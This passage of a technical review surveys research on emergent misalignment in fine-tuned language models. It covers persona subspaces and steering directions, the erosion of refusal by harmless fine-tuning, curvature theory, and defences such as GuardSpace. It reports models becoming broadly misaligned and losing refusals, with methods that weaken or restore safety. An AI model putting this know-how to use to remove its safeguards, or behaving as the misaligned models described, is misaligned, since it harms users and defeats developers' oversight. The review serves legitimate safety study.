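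However, Ponkshe and colleagues derived their subspaces from alignment or safety training as a whole, much of which is not specific to refusal. For a stricter test, researchers could train many pairs of models on the same prompts, one to refuse and the other to comply, and build a subspace from the weight differences within each pair. They could then repeat the projection experiments with this subspace and compare the results with those from random subspaces of the same size. If removing this subspace from a mixed update reduced harm much more than usefulness, safety would be more separable than the results from the full alignment update suggest.

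## Emergent misalignment: different weight updates, similar internal representations

Fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations can make it misbehave broadly, even though these datasets have little text in common. Researchers can therefore compare models that reached similar misbehaviour through different training data. This comparison is about the closest existing test of whether different weight changes can produce the same mechanism.

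Most of the misalignment rates below use the scoring rule of Betley and colleagues. A second language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

### A direction that transfers between fine-tunes

Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice. They computed a misalignment direction as the difference between the model's average activations on misaligned answers and on aligned answers. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026), Soligo and colleagues then added such a direction to the original model's activations and removed it from those of several fine-tuned models.

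Adding the direction in the middle layers made up to 50% of the original model's answers misaligned. Removing a direction taken from a medical fine-tune also reduced misaligned answers in a sports fine-tune, from 20.2% to 4.5%. The medical model had nine rank-1 LoRA adapters and the sports model had 336 of higher rank, so the two updates differed in form as well as in training data.

Even a single rank-1 adapter, with the update b aᵀ, caused emergent misalignment. Although this adapter can only add multiples of b to the activations, b had a cosine of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction computed from activations at the same layer. In this model's 5,120-dimensional activations, cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of 0.014, so the overlap is small but probably real.

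The researchers found some support for two explanations. The vector b may contain the misalignment direction along with a large component that has no effect. Removing the activation direction from b cut misalignment by 30%, so the small overlap accounts for part of the effect. The two vectors may also have similar effects in later layers. When the researchers added each one to the model separately, the resulting changes in those layers reached a cosine similarity of 0.42.

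The cosine of 0.04 is between a direction that weights write and a direction found in activations, not between two fine-tuning updates. Still, it shows that an update may barely resemble the activation change it causes.

Runs on different datasets could end up with a common direction because they all find the same easy solution. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Soligo and colleagues, which found that general misalignment is easier to learn than misalignment on one topic, by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a different solution by varying the learning-rate schedule while training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, but no schedule gave a clearly better-aligned model at a similar or lower training loss.

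### A subspace present before the bad training

Nadaf looked for a common structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The method has three steps:

1. Have the model write a response under a neutral instruction.
2. Feed the same response back twice, once after an instruction that describes the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one that describes the writer as carefully cautious.
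3. Subtract the activations and find the strongest directions among the differences.

Because the response is identical both times, the differences reflect the information the model received about the writer, not the response itself. Nadaf calls the result a persona subspace.

The four-dimensional subspaces for medicine, finance, sports and code had an average overlap of 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more across topics, at 0.801, so high overlap alone does not show that a subspace concerns misalignment. But the shared persona subspace had an overlap of only 0.182 with the shared style subspace.

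The next comparison used three published LoRA fine-tunes of this model, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. After Nadaf removed a common component, the fine-tunes' activation shifts agreed at 0.90. The same calculation on matched random adapters gave 0.11.

Random adapters are a weak baseline, however, like the Gaussian noise discussed earlier. Fine-tunes on good advice in the same format might also shift the activations in a common direction. The 0.90 similarity therefore shows that the three fine-tunes had similar effects inside the model, but not how much of that similarity is specific to misalignment.

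There is also some behavioural evidence, from the only pair of topics with enough suitable prompts to test. Training on bad financial advice raised the model's preference for misaligned answers on medical prompts, and training on bad medical advice raised it on financial prompts. The increase on medical prompts was almost five times as large as the increase on financial prompts.

### Blocking the subspace in activations and in weights

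The opening section compared blocking the persona subspace in activations with blocking it in weight gradients. These are two of a larger set of interventions, all of which used versions of that subspace at three middle layers. The table gives the share of misaligned answers under each intervention.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Block it in the activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with no block, 27.5% with a random subspace blocked |
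| Block it in the weight gradients | 26.6% | 26.7% with no block |
| Keep only its part of the weight gradients | 11.5% | 26.7% with no restriction |
| Remove it from the activations of a finished fine-tune | 17.7% | 27.9% unmodified, 28.2% with a random subspace removed |
| Add its leading direction to the original model's activations | up to 45.4% | 0.0% with a random direction |

The first and last rows show that the subspace can carry broad misalignment. The misbehaviour did not form without it, and adding it produced misbehaviour in a model with no harmful training.

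The gradient block stops the trained matrices from writing directly into the subspace. They can still write elsewhere, and the unchanged parts of later layers may convert that output into activity inside the subspace. Changes to different layers can produce the same final activation, as updates P and Q did in the two-layer example, so blocking one way of writing a signal does not necessarily prevent it from forming.

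Subtracting the subspace's component from a finished update also did not reduce misalignment. That component made up only 0.3% of the weight change. If this is a share of the squared length, it is close to chance, since 12 random output directions out of 5,120 would contain 0.23% on average. An activation pattern that controls the behaviour can therefore be almost undetectable in the weights.

The activation block also removed the narrow behaviour, which fell from about 90% of scored answers to none. This drop partly reflects how it was measured, because Nadaf used the same alignment scores for the narrow task and the broad misbehaviour. Nadaf did not test the blocked model's abilities more broadly, so the block may have removed its capacity to play any bad character, not only a tendency to misbehave.

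The random control in the first row also has a weakness, because it matches the number of blocked directions but not how strongly the model uses them. A few random directions account for very little of a typical activation, whereas the persona subspace accounts for much more. Blocking other heavily used directions would be a stricter control.

Removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Nadaf could not tell whether the trained misbehaviour has other routes to the output or whether removing the subspace after training is less effective than blocking it during training. All the results come from one 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with LoRA.

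### The write core

Nadaf looked for a common structure in the weights themselves, starting from the three published updates. The analysis covered the middle layers' attention output and MLP down matrices, which write into the running list of activations. Nadaf took the four strongest output directions from each update, combined them, and kept the eight strongest overall, which he calls the write core.

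Fine-tuning changes the weights about a hundred times more along the write core than along typical directions. Some of this concentration is expected, because the core comes from fine-tuning updates. Moving the weights along the core also disturbed the model's predictions about seven times as much as moving them along a matched random core. But a core built from harmless fine-tunes might have the same properties, and Nadaf did not build one. That control matters because Altaf's unrelated fine-tunes shared output directions well above chance.

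Preventing a harmful fine-tune from writing into the core had a modest effect. It reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers 3.6 times as much as the same constraint on a random core, but the share of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. It also made the model much worse at portraying a capable bad character on request, which the random constraint did not.

Nadaf interprets the write core and the persona subspace as two sides of one structure, but did not measure their overlap. The failed edits after training do not establish whether this interpretation is correct, because none of them changed the write core.

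Another measurement shows why an update's direction is a poor guide to misalignment. Nadaf computed the gradient, the direction in weight space that most increases the original model's preference for misaligned answers, and compared it with several weight changes.

| Weight change | Cosine with that gradient |
|---|---|
| First training step on insecure code | 0.019 |
| First training step on harmless chat | 0.024 |
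| Finished updates of the three misaligned models | 0.003 to 0.004 |
| Random change | 0.000003 |

Of the three kinds of training, harmless chat scored higher than insecure code, and the updates that had produced misaligned models scored lowest. A developer who ranked weight changes by this cosine would therefore flag the wrong data. The gradient describes only very small changes from the starting weights, and a full training run moves the weights much further.

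### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same data

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. They also used bad medical advice, and paired each harmful dataset with a harmless control. The table shows the share of misaligned answers from the instruction-tuned version of the model.

| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.4% | 0.3% |
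| Secure code | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The code figures combine four seeds, while the medical figures come from one. The difference on insecure code also appeared in the base model and when both methods used the same training software and learning rate. One of the five LoRA seeds showed no more misalignment than its control.

The activations differed as well. Drake and Eberstadt estimated a misalignment direction from LoRA models' answers and compared it with the average activation shift in each fine-tune. In the first seed, the cosine between the two was +0.11 after LoRA training on insecure code and −0.10 after full fine-tuning, compared with about 0 for random directions. With a different set of texts, both cosines were negative, but full fine-tuning still gave the lower one. The finding that full fine-tuning gives a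 lower cosine than LoRA is therefore better supported than the finding that their signs differ.

Full fine-tuning also moved the model away from the misalignment direction when the training code was secure. Over four seeds, the average cosine was −0.073 for insecure code and −0.065 for secure code.

The researchers suggest that full fine-tuning is flexible enough to learn a separate solution for writing insecure code, whereas LoRA relies on a misaligned persona the model already has. In a test with one seed per rank, misalignment fell as LoRA's rank rose, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. The higher-rank adapters also reached a lower training loss, so rank and the amount of learning changed together.

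An earlier experiment, in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025), found a different pattern at low ranks. Cundy trained the code-specialised version of the model at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds each. Misalignment was low at the smallest ranks, peaked near rank 50 and then fell. But the rates were only about 2%, and most of the effect came from two questions. Both experiments suggest that the form of the update affects how far misalignment spreads, but the worst rank differed between them.

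The size of the update does not seem to explain the difference between the methods. Drake and Eberstadt added a penalty that kept the fully fine-tuned weights close to their starting values. With the strongest penalty, the model stopped writing insecure code, and still only about 1% of its answers were misaligned.

The researchers again found a weak trace of the behaviour in the weights. In the late layers, LoRA updates from insecure code had 3.7 times as much of their squared length along the misalignment direction as chance predicts, compared with 1.7 times for LoRA updates from secure code and 1.4 times for full fine-tuning on either dataset. In a 5,120-dimensional space, 3.7 times chance is still only 0.07% of the squared length. The researchers did not find this concentration along a second misalignment direction, which they built without using the fine-tuned models.

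These results suggest that LoRA and full fine-tuning can reach different solutions from the same data. They do not show that emergent misalignment has two mechanisms, because the fully fine-tuned code models were hardly misaligned. The medical models offer a better test, since both methods made them misbehave at similar rates. If a direction from the LoRA medical model reduced misalignment in the fully fine-tuned one, the two methods would probably share at least part of a mechanism.

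### When steering away makes misalignment worse

As a precaution, Drake and Eberstadt tried pushing models away from a direction that may carry misalignment during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. They ran three seeds at each of two model sizes.

| Model | No steering | Steering away from misalignment | Steering along a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5% to 19.4% |
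| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

Steering the model away from the misalignment direction during training increased misalignment in every seed. The researchers think the model learns to compensate for the steering. If the training data rewards a component of 1 along that direction and the developer subtracts 2 throughout training, the weights must learn to produce 3. When the developer stops subtracting, the component is 3 instead of 1.

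Projection doesn't create this incentive, because it sets the component to 0 whatever the weights produce. Drake and Eberstadt used projection when they trained LoRA models on insecure code. Across three seeds, 0.8% to 2.0% of coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% to 10.0% when they projected out a random direction.

They suggest that removing the direction works when misalignment is a shortcut for learning something covert, such as insecure code, and can backfire when the training data is openly harmful. But Nadaf used projection to prevent misalignment when training on openly harmful financial and sports advice, so the kind of data cannot be the whole explanation. The two groups also used different operations, training methods and models. Testing both steering and projection on the same medical run would separate these factors.

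The reversal is still good evidence that the direction matters, since random steering did not have the same effect. But moving along it does not always produce misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt steered full fine-tuning on insecure code towards misalignment, only 0.5% of answers were misaligned, the same rate as without steering.

### Evidence for several directions

The same researchers found much less agreement between datasets than Nadaf did. They estimated a separate misalignment direction for each type of training data (code, medical, financial and sports). Before comparing the directions, they whitened the activations, rescaling them so that the model's most variable directions no longer dominate the cosine similarity.

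After whitening, the code and medical directions had a cosine of 0.27, and the other five pairs had cosines between 0.03 and 0.12. Directions from code models that differed only in seed had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so noise in the estimates can't explain the low values. Whitening had a large effect, lowering the cosine for finance and sports from 0.57 to 0.04.

An intervention supports the same conclusion. Removing a medical model's own misalignment direction from its late layers cut its misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, but removing the code model's direction did not reduce them. This conflicts with the successful transfer that Soligo and colleagues reported. However, they used LoRA models that had all learned to give bad advice, while this test applied a direction from a LoRA code model to a fully fine-tuned medical model.

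The 0.90 agreement and the low whitened cosines measure different things. Nadaf compared how far each fine-tune shifted the activations of a 14-billion-parameter model. Drake and Eberstadt compared misaligned with aligned answers in a 32-billion-parameter model and then whitened the result. Calculating both measures on the same models would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

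A draft by Hunter argues more strongly for separate mechanisms. It compares activation-steering vectors from six misaligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The vectors fell into three pairs. The two medical vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.85, the finance and sports vectors 0.75, and the vectors from models trained on profanity and on malicious code 0.41. The average medical vector was 100.2 degrees from the average vector of the profanity and malicious-code pair, a cosine similarity of −0.18.

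Hunter takes this as evidence of independent mechanisms, but independent directions in 4,096 dimensions should have cosines within a few hundredths of zero. The medical and profanity vectors had a cosine of −0.235, about 15 standard deviations below the zero expected by chance. They seem to share a component with opposite signs, which might just be the difference between formal and informal language. The vectors also came from slightly different layers in different models, which can lower their cosines. The draft's introduction also describes a dominant shared component, which contradicts its results.

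Its most useful finding is that vectors from the profanity and malicious-code models were 57% to 64% effective in models trained on bad advice, while vectors from the bad-advice models were only 12% to 15% effective in the profanity and malicious-code models. Nearly perpendicular directions can therefore have related effects on behaviour, as the rank-1 adapter result already suggested. This asymmetry would be hard to explain if all six models used one interchangeable direction.

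### Opposed gradients and the erosion of alignment

In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) compared gradients before any harmful training, using 400 examples of insecure code and 400 from the control of Betley and colleagues, in which the user asks for the same flawed code for a legitimate purpose. For one attention matrix, gradients from the same dataset tended to point in similar directions, while those from different datasets were often perpendicular or opposed. Giordani concludes that the two kinds of request push the model in different and possibly opposing directions.

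The opposition is weaker evidence than it looks, because Giordani subtracted the average gradient before computing the cosines. When two groups are the same size, subtracting their overall average leaves two group averages that are exactly opposite. Suppose 90% of each gradient's squared length is common to all the examples, 5% depends on the dataset and 5% is individual variation. Two gradients from different datasets then have a cosine of 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, so they point in similar directions. After the common part is subtracted, their cosine is −0.05/0.10 = −0.5, which makes them look opposed.

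Nadaf made a similar comparison in another Qwen model without this subtraction. For each group of test prompts, Nadaf measured how far a first training step on each dataset would raise the preference for misaligned answers. The effects of the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99, and insecure code raised the preference by only about 7% more than the other dataset. The purpose of the request does change what the model learns, but it adds only a little to a large effect that both datasets share. Giordani also warns that differences in the structure of the datasets could have caused the result.

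Giordani argues more broadly that narrow fine-tuning erodes earlier alignment and lets the base model's behaviour return. The misaligned model assigned harmful text about the same probability as the base model did, and in later layers its activations moved back towards the base model's. If many kinds of bad data simply wore away the same alignment training, different fine-tunes would have similar effects without teaching the models anything in common.

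But the return towards the base model is not specific to harmful behaviour. The misaligned model's probabilities were also much closer to the base model's than to the aligned model's on a set of truthful answers. Drake and Eberstadt found that every fine-tune of the instruction-tuned model on code had moved back towards the base model by a similar amount, with cosines of −0.75 to −0.80 with the direction from base to aligned. These included the secure-code models and the fully fine-tuned models, which were hardly misaligned. Erosion may contribute to emergent misalignment, but it was not sufficient to cause it in these models.

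Giordani also reports a direction common to insecure code and toxic conversation. That analysis compared only the base and aligned models, so it shows that alignment training changed how the model processes both kinds of text, but not that the harmful fine-tune acted through the same direction.

### From a shared representation to a shared mechanism

A direction in the activations is an intermediate result of a computation. Two fine-tunes can produce the same intermediate result in different ways, and everything that follows from it is then the same in both. Matching activations can therefore show that two models share the later part of a mechanism, but not whether they share the earlier part.

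For models trained on bad advice, the evidence for a shared later part is fairly strong. The interventions support it more than the 0.90 agreement does, especially the one in which Soligo and colleagues reduced misbehaviour in one fine-tune using a direction taken from another. But the sharing is incomplete. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from a finished model, about two thirds of the misalignment remained, and Drake and Eberstadt's code direction did not reduce misalignment in their medical model. A single direction therefore seems unlikely to account for every kind of emergent misalignment.

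Haseeb and Tahir transplanted attention heads between fine-tunes, and their results provide some evidence about the earlier part. But they studied only LoRA fine-tunes of one small model on bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show whether models fine-tuned on code or fully fine-tuned models use the same heads.

The evidence that the updates differ is weaker than the evidence that the activations agree. The cosine of 0.04 and the 0.3% component both come from comparing an update with an activation direction, not with another misaligned model's update. Nadaf cites Arturi and colleagues (2025), who found that fine-tuning on different narrow tasks changes overlapping low-rank parts of the weights. The updates may therefore have more in common than these small numbers suggest.

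Even truly perpendicular updates could depend on the same existing weights. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested this by pruning weights, or setting them to zero. The researchers used one harmful dataset to identify weights involved in emergent misalignment, then pruned them from the original model before fine-tuning it. Pruning reduced emergent misalignment, often even when the fine-tuning used a different harmful dataset, and largely preserved the model's general usefulness. The fine-tunes therefore seem to have relied on a shared mechanism already present in the original model. Comparing updates could miss that mechanism entirely, because an update contains only what training changed.

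## Benign fine-tuning and drift into safety-sensitive directions

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the training data contains nothing harmful. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and harmless dataset. Training on mathematics problems lowered the average refusal rate by at most 5.6 percentage points, but training on general instructions lowered it by 26 to 44 points. Training on code made almost no difference to Qwen3-4B's refusal rate but lowered Llama 3.2 3B's by 64.5 points.

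Such losses can occur even if refusal depends on a small set of weight directions, as the pruning experiments of Wei and colleagues suggested it does. An update from unrelated training should be nearly perpendicular to these directions because the weight space has billions of dimensions, but a tiny component along a sensitive direction may cause most of the damage. Training that starts out perpendicular to the sensitive directions can also bend towards them later.

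### Curvature and the Fisher matrix

To compare a model's answers before and after a weight change Δ, we can use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is 0 if both versions give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move apart. For a small change, the divergence on a set of harmful prompts is about

½ΔᵀFΔ

where F is the Fisher matrix. For any answer that the original model might give, let s be the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the weights. Averaging the matrix ssᵀ over prompts and answers gives F. The expression ΔᵀFΔ is therefore the average of (s·Δ)², where s·Δ is roughly how much the weight change alters an answer's log-probability. The eigenvalues of F are curvatures, which measure how steeply the loss of safety rises along each of a set of perpendicular directions.

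Springer and colleagues use this formula to measure lost safety. They assume that the original model's answers are ideal, so any departure from them counts as damage, even if the new answer is more cautious.

Suppose a model has only two directions, one with curvature 1,000 and the other with curvature 1. An update of length 0.1 has 1% of its squared length in the sensitive direction, so its squared components are 0.0001 and 0.0099. The safety loss is

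½(1,000 × 0.0001 + 1 × 0.0099) = ½(0.1 + 0.0099) ≈ 0.055

The sensitive component causes 91% of this loss, although the update is 84 degrees from the sensitive direction. Even at 88.2 degrees, the sensitive component would cause half of the loss.

### The loss from a random update

High dimension can still make up for high curvature. Springer and colleagues prove that if fine-tuning moved n weights a distance η in a random direction, the expected safety loss would be about

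η² tr(F) / 2n

where tr(F) is the sum of the curvatures. Suppose a model has a billion weights, and 1,000 directions have a curvature of 1,000 while the rest have none. The average curvature is then 0.001, so a random update does a millionth of the damage of an equally long update in a sensitive direction. The same theorem shows that a random update is very unlikely to do much worse than this, provided that the curvature outside the sensitive directions is negligible.

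Real fine-tuning does far more damage. Springer and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which ordinary instruction data sharply reduced refusal within five training steps. This shows that real updates are not random, but it does not explain why they do harm. The fine-tuning gradient might have a sizeable component in the sensitive directions from the first step. Drift into those directions would then grow in proportion to training time t and the safety loss as t², which would be enough to explain the harm. The main theory concerns the less obvious case, in which the first step is almost perpendicular to every sensitive direction.

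### How a perpendicular path can bend

The theory rests on three conditions:

1. Almost all the curvature of the safety loss lies in a few directions, and each of these has a curvature of at least λ.
2. The first fine-tuning gradient, g, has a component of at most ε along these directions, where ε is small.
3. As the weights move, the fine-tuning gradient turns towards the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues call this curvature coupling and write γ for its minimum strength.

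They model training as gradient flow, a continuous path that always moves in the direction −g. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. After a short time t the weights have moved by about −tg, which changes the gradient by about −tHg. The path therefore speeds up in the direction Hg, and its total displacement is

θ(t) − θ₀ = −tg + ½t²Hg + terms of order t³

The second condition makes the first term nearly harmless. The third condition gives the other term a component in the sensitive directions. It requires that ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ, where P projects onto the sensitive directions and F^½ weights each one by the square root of its curvature.

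A model with two weights shows the effect. Let x have no influence on safety, let y have a curvature of 1,000, and let the fine-tuning loss be −x + xy. At the starting point (0, 0) the gradient is (−1, 0), so training at first changes only x. Once x is positive, however, lowering y also lowers the fine-tuning loss. The path is approximately x = t and y = −t²/2, which gives a safety loss of

½ × 1,000 × (t²/2)² = 125t⁴

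Between t = 0.1 and t = 0.2, the loss grows 16-fold, from 0.0125 to 0.2. The update still looks almost perpendicular to the sensitive direction, with the angle falling only from 87 to 84 degrees.

In the general case, the drift weighted by curvature is at least γt²/2, minus error terms. Squaring and halving this gives a safety loss of γ²t⁴/8. Springer and colleagues suggest that this t⁴ growth could explain why refusal seems to collapse suddenly.

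### Limits of the t⁴ result

The proof does not establish t⁴ growth from the start of training. The quadratic formula for the safety loss has an error of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t. If the error is as large as Ct³, the lower bound becomes positive only after t exceeds 8C/γ², by which point the expansion may no longer be accurate.

The gap partly closes in the ideal case where the safety loss has exactly zero curvature along the first gradient. Answer probabilities then do not change to first order, so the KL divergence has no t² or t³ term. The loss normally starts at t⁴, although its size depends on more than γ. If any overlap remains, the loss initially grows as t². In the two-weight model, a first gradient with a sensitive component of 0.01 would cause more drift than bending does until t = 0.02.

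The sensitive directions can also rotate as the weights change. Springer and colleagues show that their result still holds if the coupling is strong enough to outweigh the rotation. They describe the loss of alignment as inevitable under their conditions, so the practical risk depends on how often real fine-tuning meets those conditions.

### Fisher spectra and the overlap score

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B. The full Fisher matrix is too large to compute, so they treated each weight matrix separately and used a random projection to compress each of its gradients to 4,096 numbers. They estimated F from 100 safe answers, and its eigenvalues fell steeply for every type of weight matrix. This supports the first condition, but 100 gradients can produce at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues out of 4,096, so some concentration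 was certain. They did not compare these eigenvalues with those from answers unrelated to safety.

They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and computed an overlap score, δᵀFδ, where δ is the compressed update. Apart from the compression and a factor of ½, this is the safety loss that the quadratic formula predicts. The table shows a judge model's harmfulness ratings, from 1 to 5, for the answers to 520 harmful requests. The first Alpaca set is a random sample of ordinary instructions, and the second contains ordinary instructions that earlier researchers had selected for damaging safety.

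| Training data | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, selected | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
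| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Under full fine-tuning, the overlap score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones. The financial and medical advice scored about as high as the openly harmful answers, while the first three datasets scored much lower. The exception was the selected Alpaca examples, the clearest case of innocent-looking data that breaks safety. They made the Llama model about as harmful as bad medical advice did, but their overlap scores did not clearly stand out from those of harmless data. The score therefore worked best on datasets whose answers were themselves bad.

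Under LoRA, the score showed no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest two possible explanations, neither of which they tested. LoRA may add strong new directions, which would make the original Fisher matrix a poor guide, or coupling may matter more when training can change the weights only in limited ways. Two of the LoRA runs on Llama left harmfulness unchanged, so fine-tuning does not always cause measurable damage.

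The overlap score estimates the damage from a finished update, whether the sensitive component was there from the first step or appeared later. Doubling an update quadruples its score, so a high score need not mean a smaller angle to the sensitive directions. The score does not measure curvature coupling, which would require H and which the researchers considered too computationally demanding. The experiments therefore test the quadratic formula for damage, but not the bending of the path or the t⁴ law.

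### Refusal after 100 harmless examples

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue instead that a fine-tuned model still represents harmful requests as harmful, but that fine-tuning disrupts the route from this representation to a refusal. They took the published instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, along with versions given extra refusal training on 256 or 10,000 examples, and fine-tuned each on harmless instructions. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the Llama models answered unsafely.

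| Starting model | Before | 100 examples, full | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, full | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published version | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| 256 refusal examples added | 0.0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| 10,000 refusal examples added | 0.0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |

The researchers describe the accompanying loss of general ability as mild. After full fine-tuning on 100 examples, the published Qwen model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 74.3% to 69.7%. But the Llama models lost 14 to 16 percentage points, so part of their collapse may reflect general damage from heavy training on very little data.

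Guo and colleagues ranked harmless examples by the cosine between each example's gradient and the gradient from openly harmful training, then trained three Llama models on the 100 examples with the lowest cosines. The models still gave unsafe answers to 53% to 55% of requests, compared with 63% to 83% after training on random examples. A second selection method gave 62% to 71%. Selecting for low cosines therefore reduced the damage but did not prevent it. This fits the idea that updates can start nearly orthogonal to safety-sensitive directions and turn toward them later in training. However, a low cosine with one harmful gradient does not guarantee a small component in every sensitive direction.

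### The evidence for a broken route

Guo and colleagues also measured Fisher matrices, and they compared refusals with unrelated data, in this case answers to science questions. Before any extra safety training, the strongest direction accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science answers. Refusal training then reduced the largest curvature for refusals by a factor of about 100 in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, that curvature rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's MLP down matrix. The corresponding rise for science answers, in a model trained on science questions, was 1.2-fold.

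The researchers interpret this rise as a sign that fine-tuning disrupted the route to refusal. It could also be a result of lost refusals, because they measured curvature using fixed refusals as the target answers. When a model is almost certain to refuse, the gradient of the refusal's log-probability is close to zero and the measured curvature is tiny. As refusal becomes less likely, the gradient grows. A model can therefore have low measured curvature before fine-tuning and still lose its refusals after 100 examples, so any warning score based on curvature at the starting weights could miss this risk.

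The researchers decoded the activations after each layer into words. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusal words still rose through the later layers, but the signal for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. They then copied the final layer's activations from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words over compliant ones. This result was almost guaranteed, because only a normalisation step and the output matrix follow the final layer, so copying its activations nearly copies the output. It therefore does not show that the final layer caused the shift towards compliant words.

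The ease of recovery is stronger evidence that some of the safety training survived. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. With no further training, starting each reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model trained on 10,000 refusal examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the model trained on 256. But an apology usually leads to a refusal in ordinary text too. Running both tests on a model that had never learned to refuse would show how much of the recovery depends on surviving safety training.

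The two accounts are compatible, since a path that bends into sensitive directions could break the route. If so, the damage might be a small weight change that leaves most of the safety mechanism intact, and a small correction could repair it.

### Harmfulness over the course of training

These results do not show the early growth that the t⁴ law describes, because under full fine-tuning most of the damage had already occurred by 100 examples. In a Llama model aligned with DPO, unsafe answers rose from 0% to 67.0% after 100 examples and only to 67.9% after 5,000. The percentage of unsafe answers also cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot grow as the fourth power of t for long.

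Longer training sometimes reverses an early rise in harmful answers. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four models with LoRA on harmless datasets and tested them after each of five passes through the data. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes and less common later. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as when they started.

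Some of the measured harm came from scoring errors. Models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions often replied to harmful requests with a single letter or word, and the automated judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Tests of any theory of safety loss need to separate such replies from actual compliance.

### Keeping updates perpendicular throughout training

Springer and colleagues argue that projecting updates away from sensitive directions protects only temporarily, because curvature bends the training path back toward them. Their theorem describes unconstrained training, so it does not show this. In the two-weight model, deleting the y component of every step keeps y at 0 however long training lasts. A fixed projection applied at every step can still fail if the sensitive directions move or if the developer chose the wrong ones.

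GuardSpace, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, keeps such a constraint in place throughout LoRA training. It runs harmful prompts through the model, records the inputs X to each weight matrix, and finds input directions that these prompts do not use. If P projects onto those unused directions, then PX = 0. GuardSpace replaces the usual update BA with BAP, so

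(W + BAP)X = WX

whatever values A and B take. If every trained matrix has the constraint, the model's outputs on those prompts stay the same however large the changes are, as in the result of Lanzillotta and Hofmann. Curvature cannot bend the path out of the constraint. The guarantee covers only the recorded prompts, however, and long lists of prompts may leave few directions completely unused.

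GuardSpace also starts the LoRA matrices from the parts of the original weights that matter least on harmful prompts. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B Chat after training on GSM8K mathematics problems, with and without harmful examples in the data. AsFT penalises updates that depart from an alignment direction.

| Method | Maths only: unsafe answers | Maths only: accuracy | 10% harmful data: unsafe answers | 10% harmful data: accuracy |
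|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 8.8% | 24.6% | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Safe LoRA | 8.8% | 24.6% | 36.0% | 23.6% |
| AsFT | 2.4% | 23.2% | 14.4% | 26.0% |
| GuardSpace | 2.8% | 26.0% | 3.6% | 28.0% |

Before fine-tuning, 2.4% of answers were unsafe. Fine-tuning on purely harmless data barely changed this rate with GuardSpace and raised it only slightly with ordinary LoRA. On the mixed data, which was a harder test, removing the projector raised unsafe answers from 3.6% to 52.0%, while removing the special starting values raised them only to 5.2%. Over eight passes through the data, attacks on the model with the projector rarely succeeded at any stage, but without it their success rate exceeded 20% after six or seven passes. A fixed constraint therefore remained effective for the whole run, contrary to the claim that such protection soon wears off.

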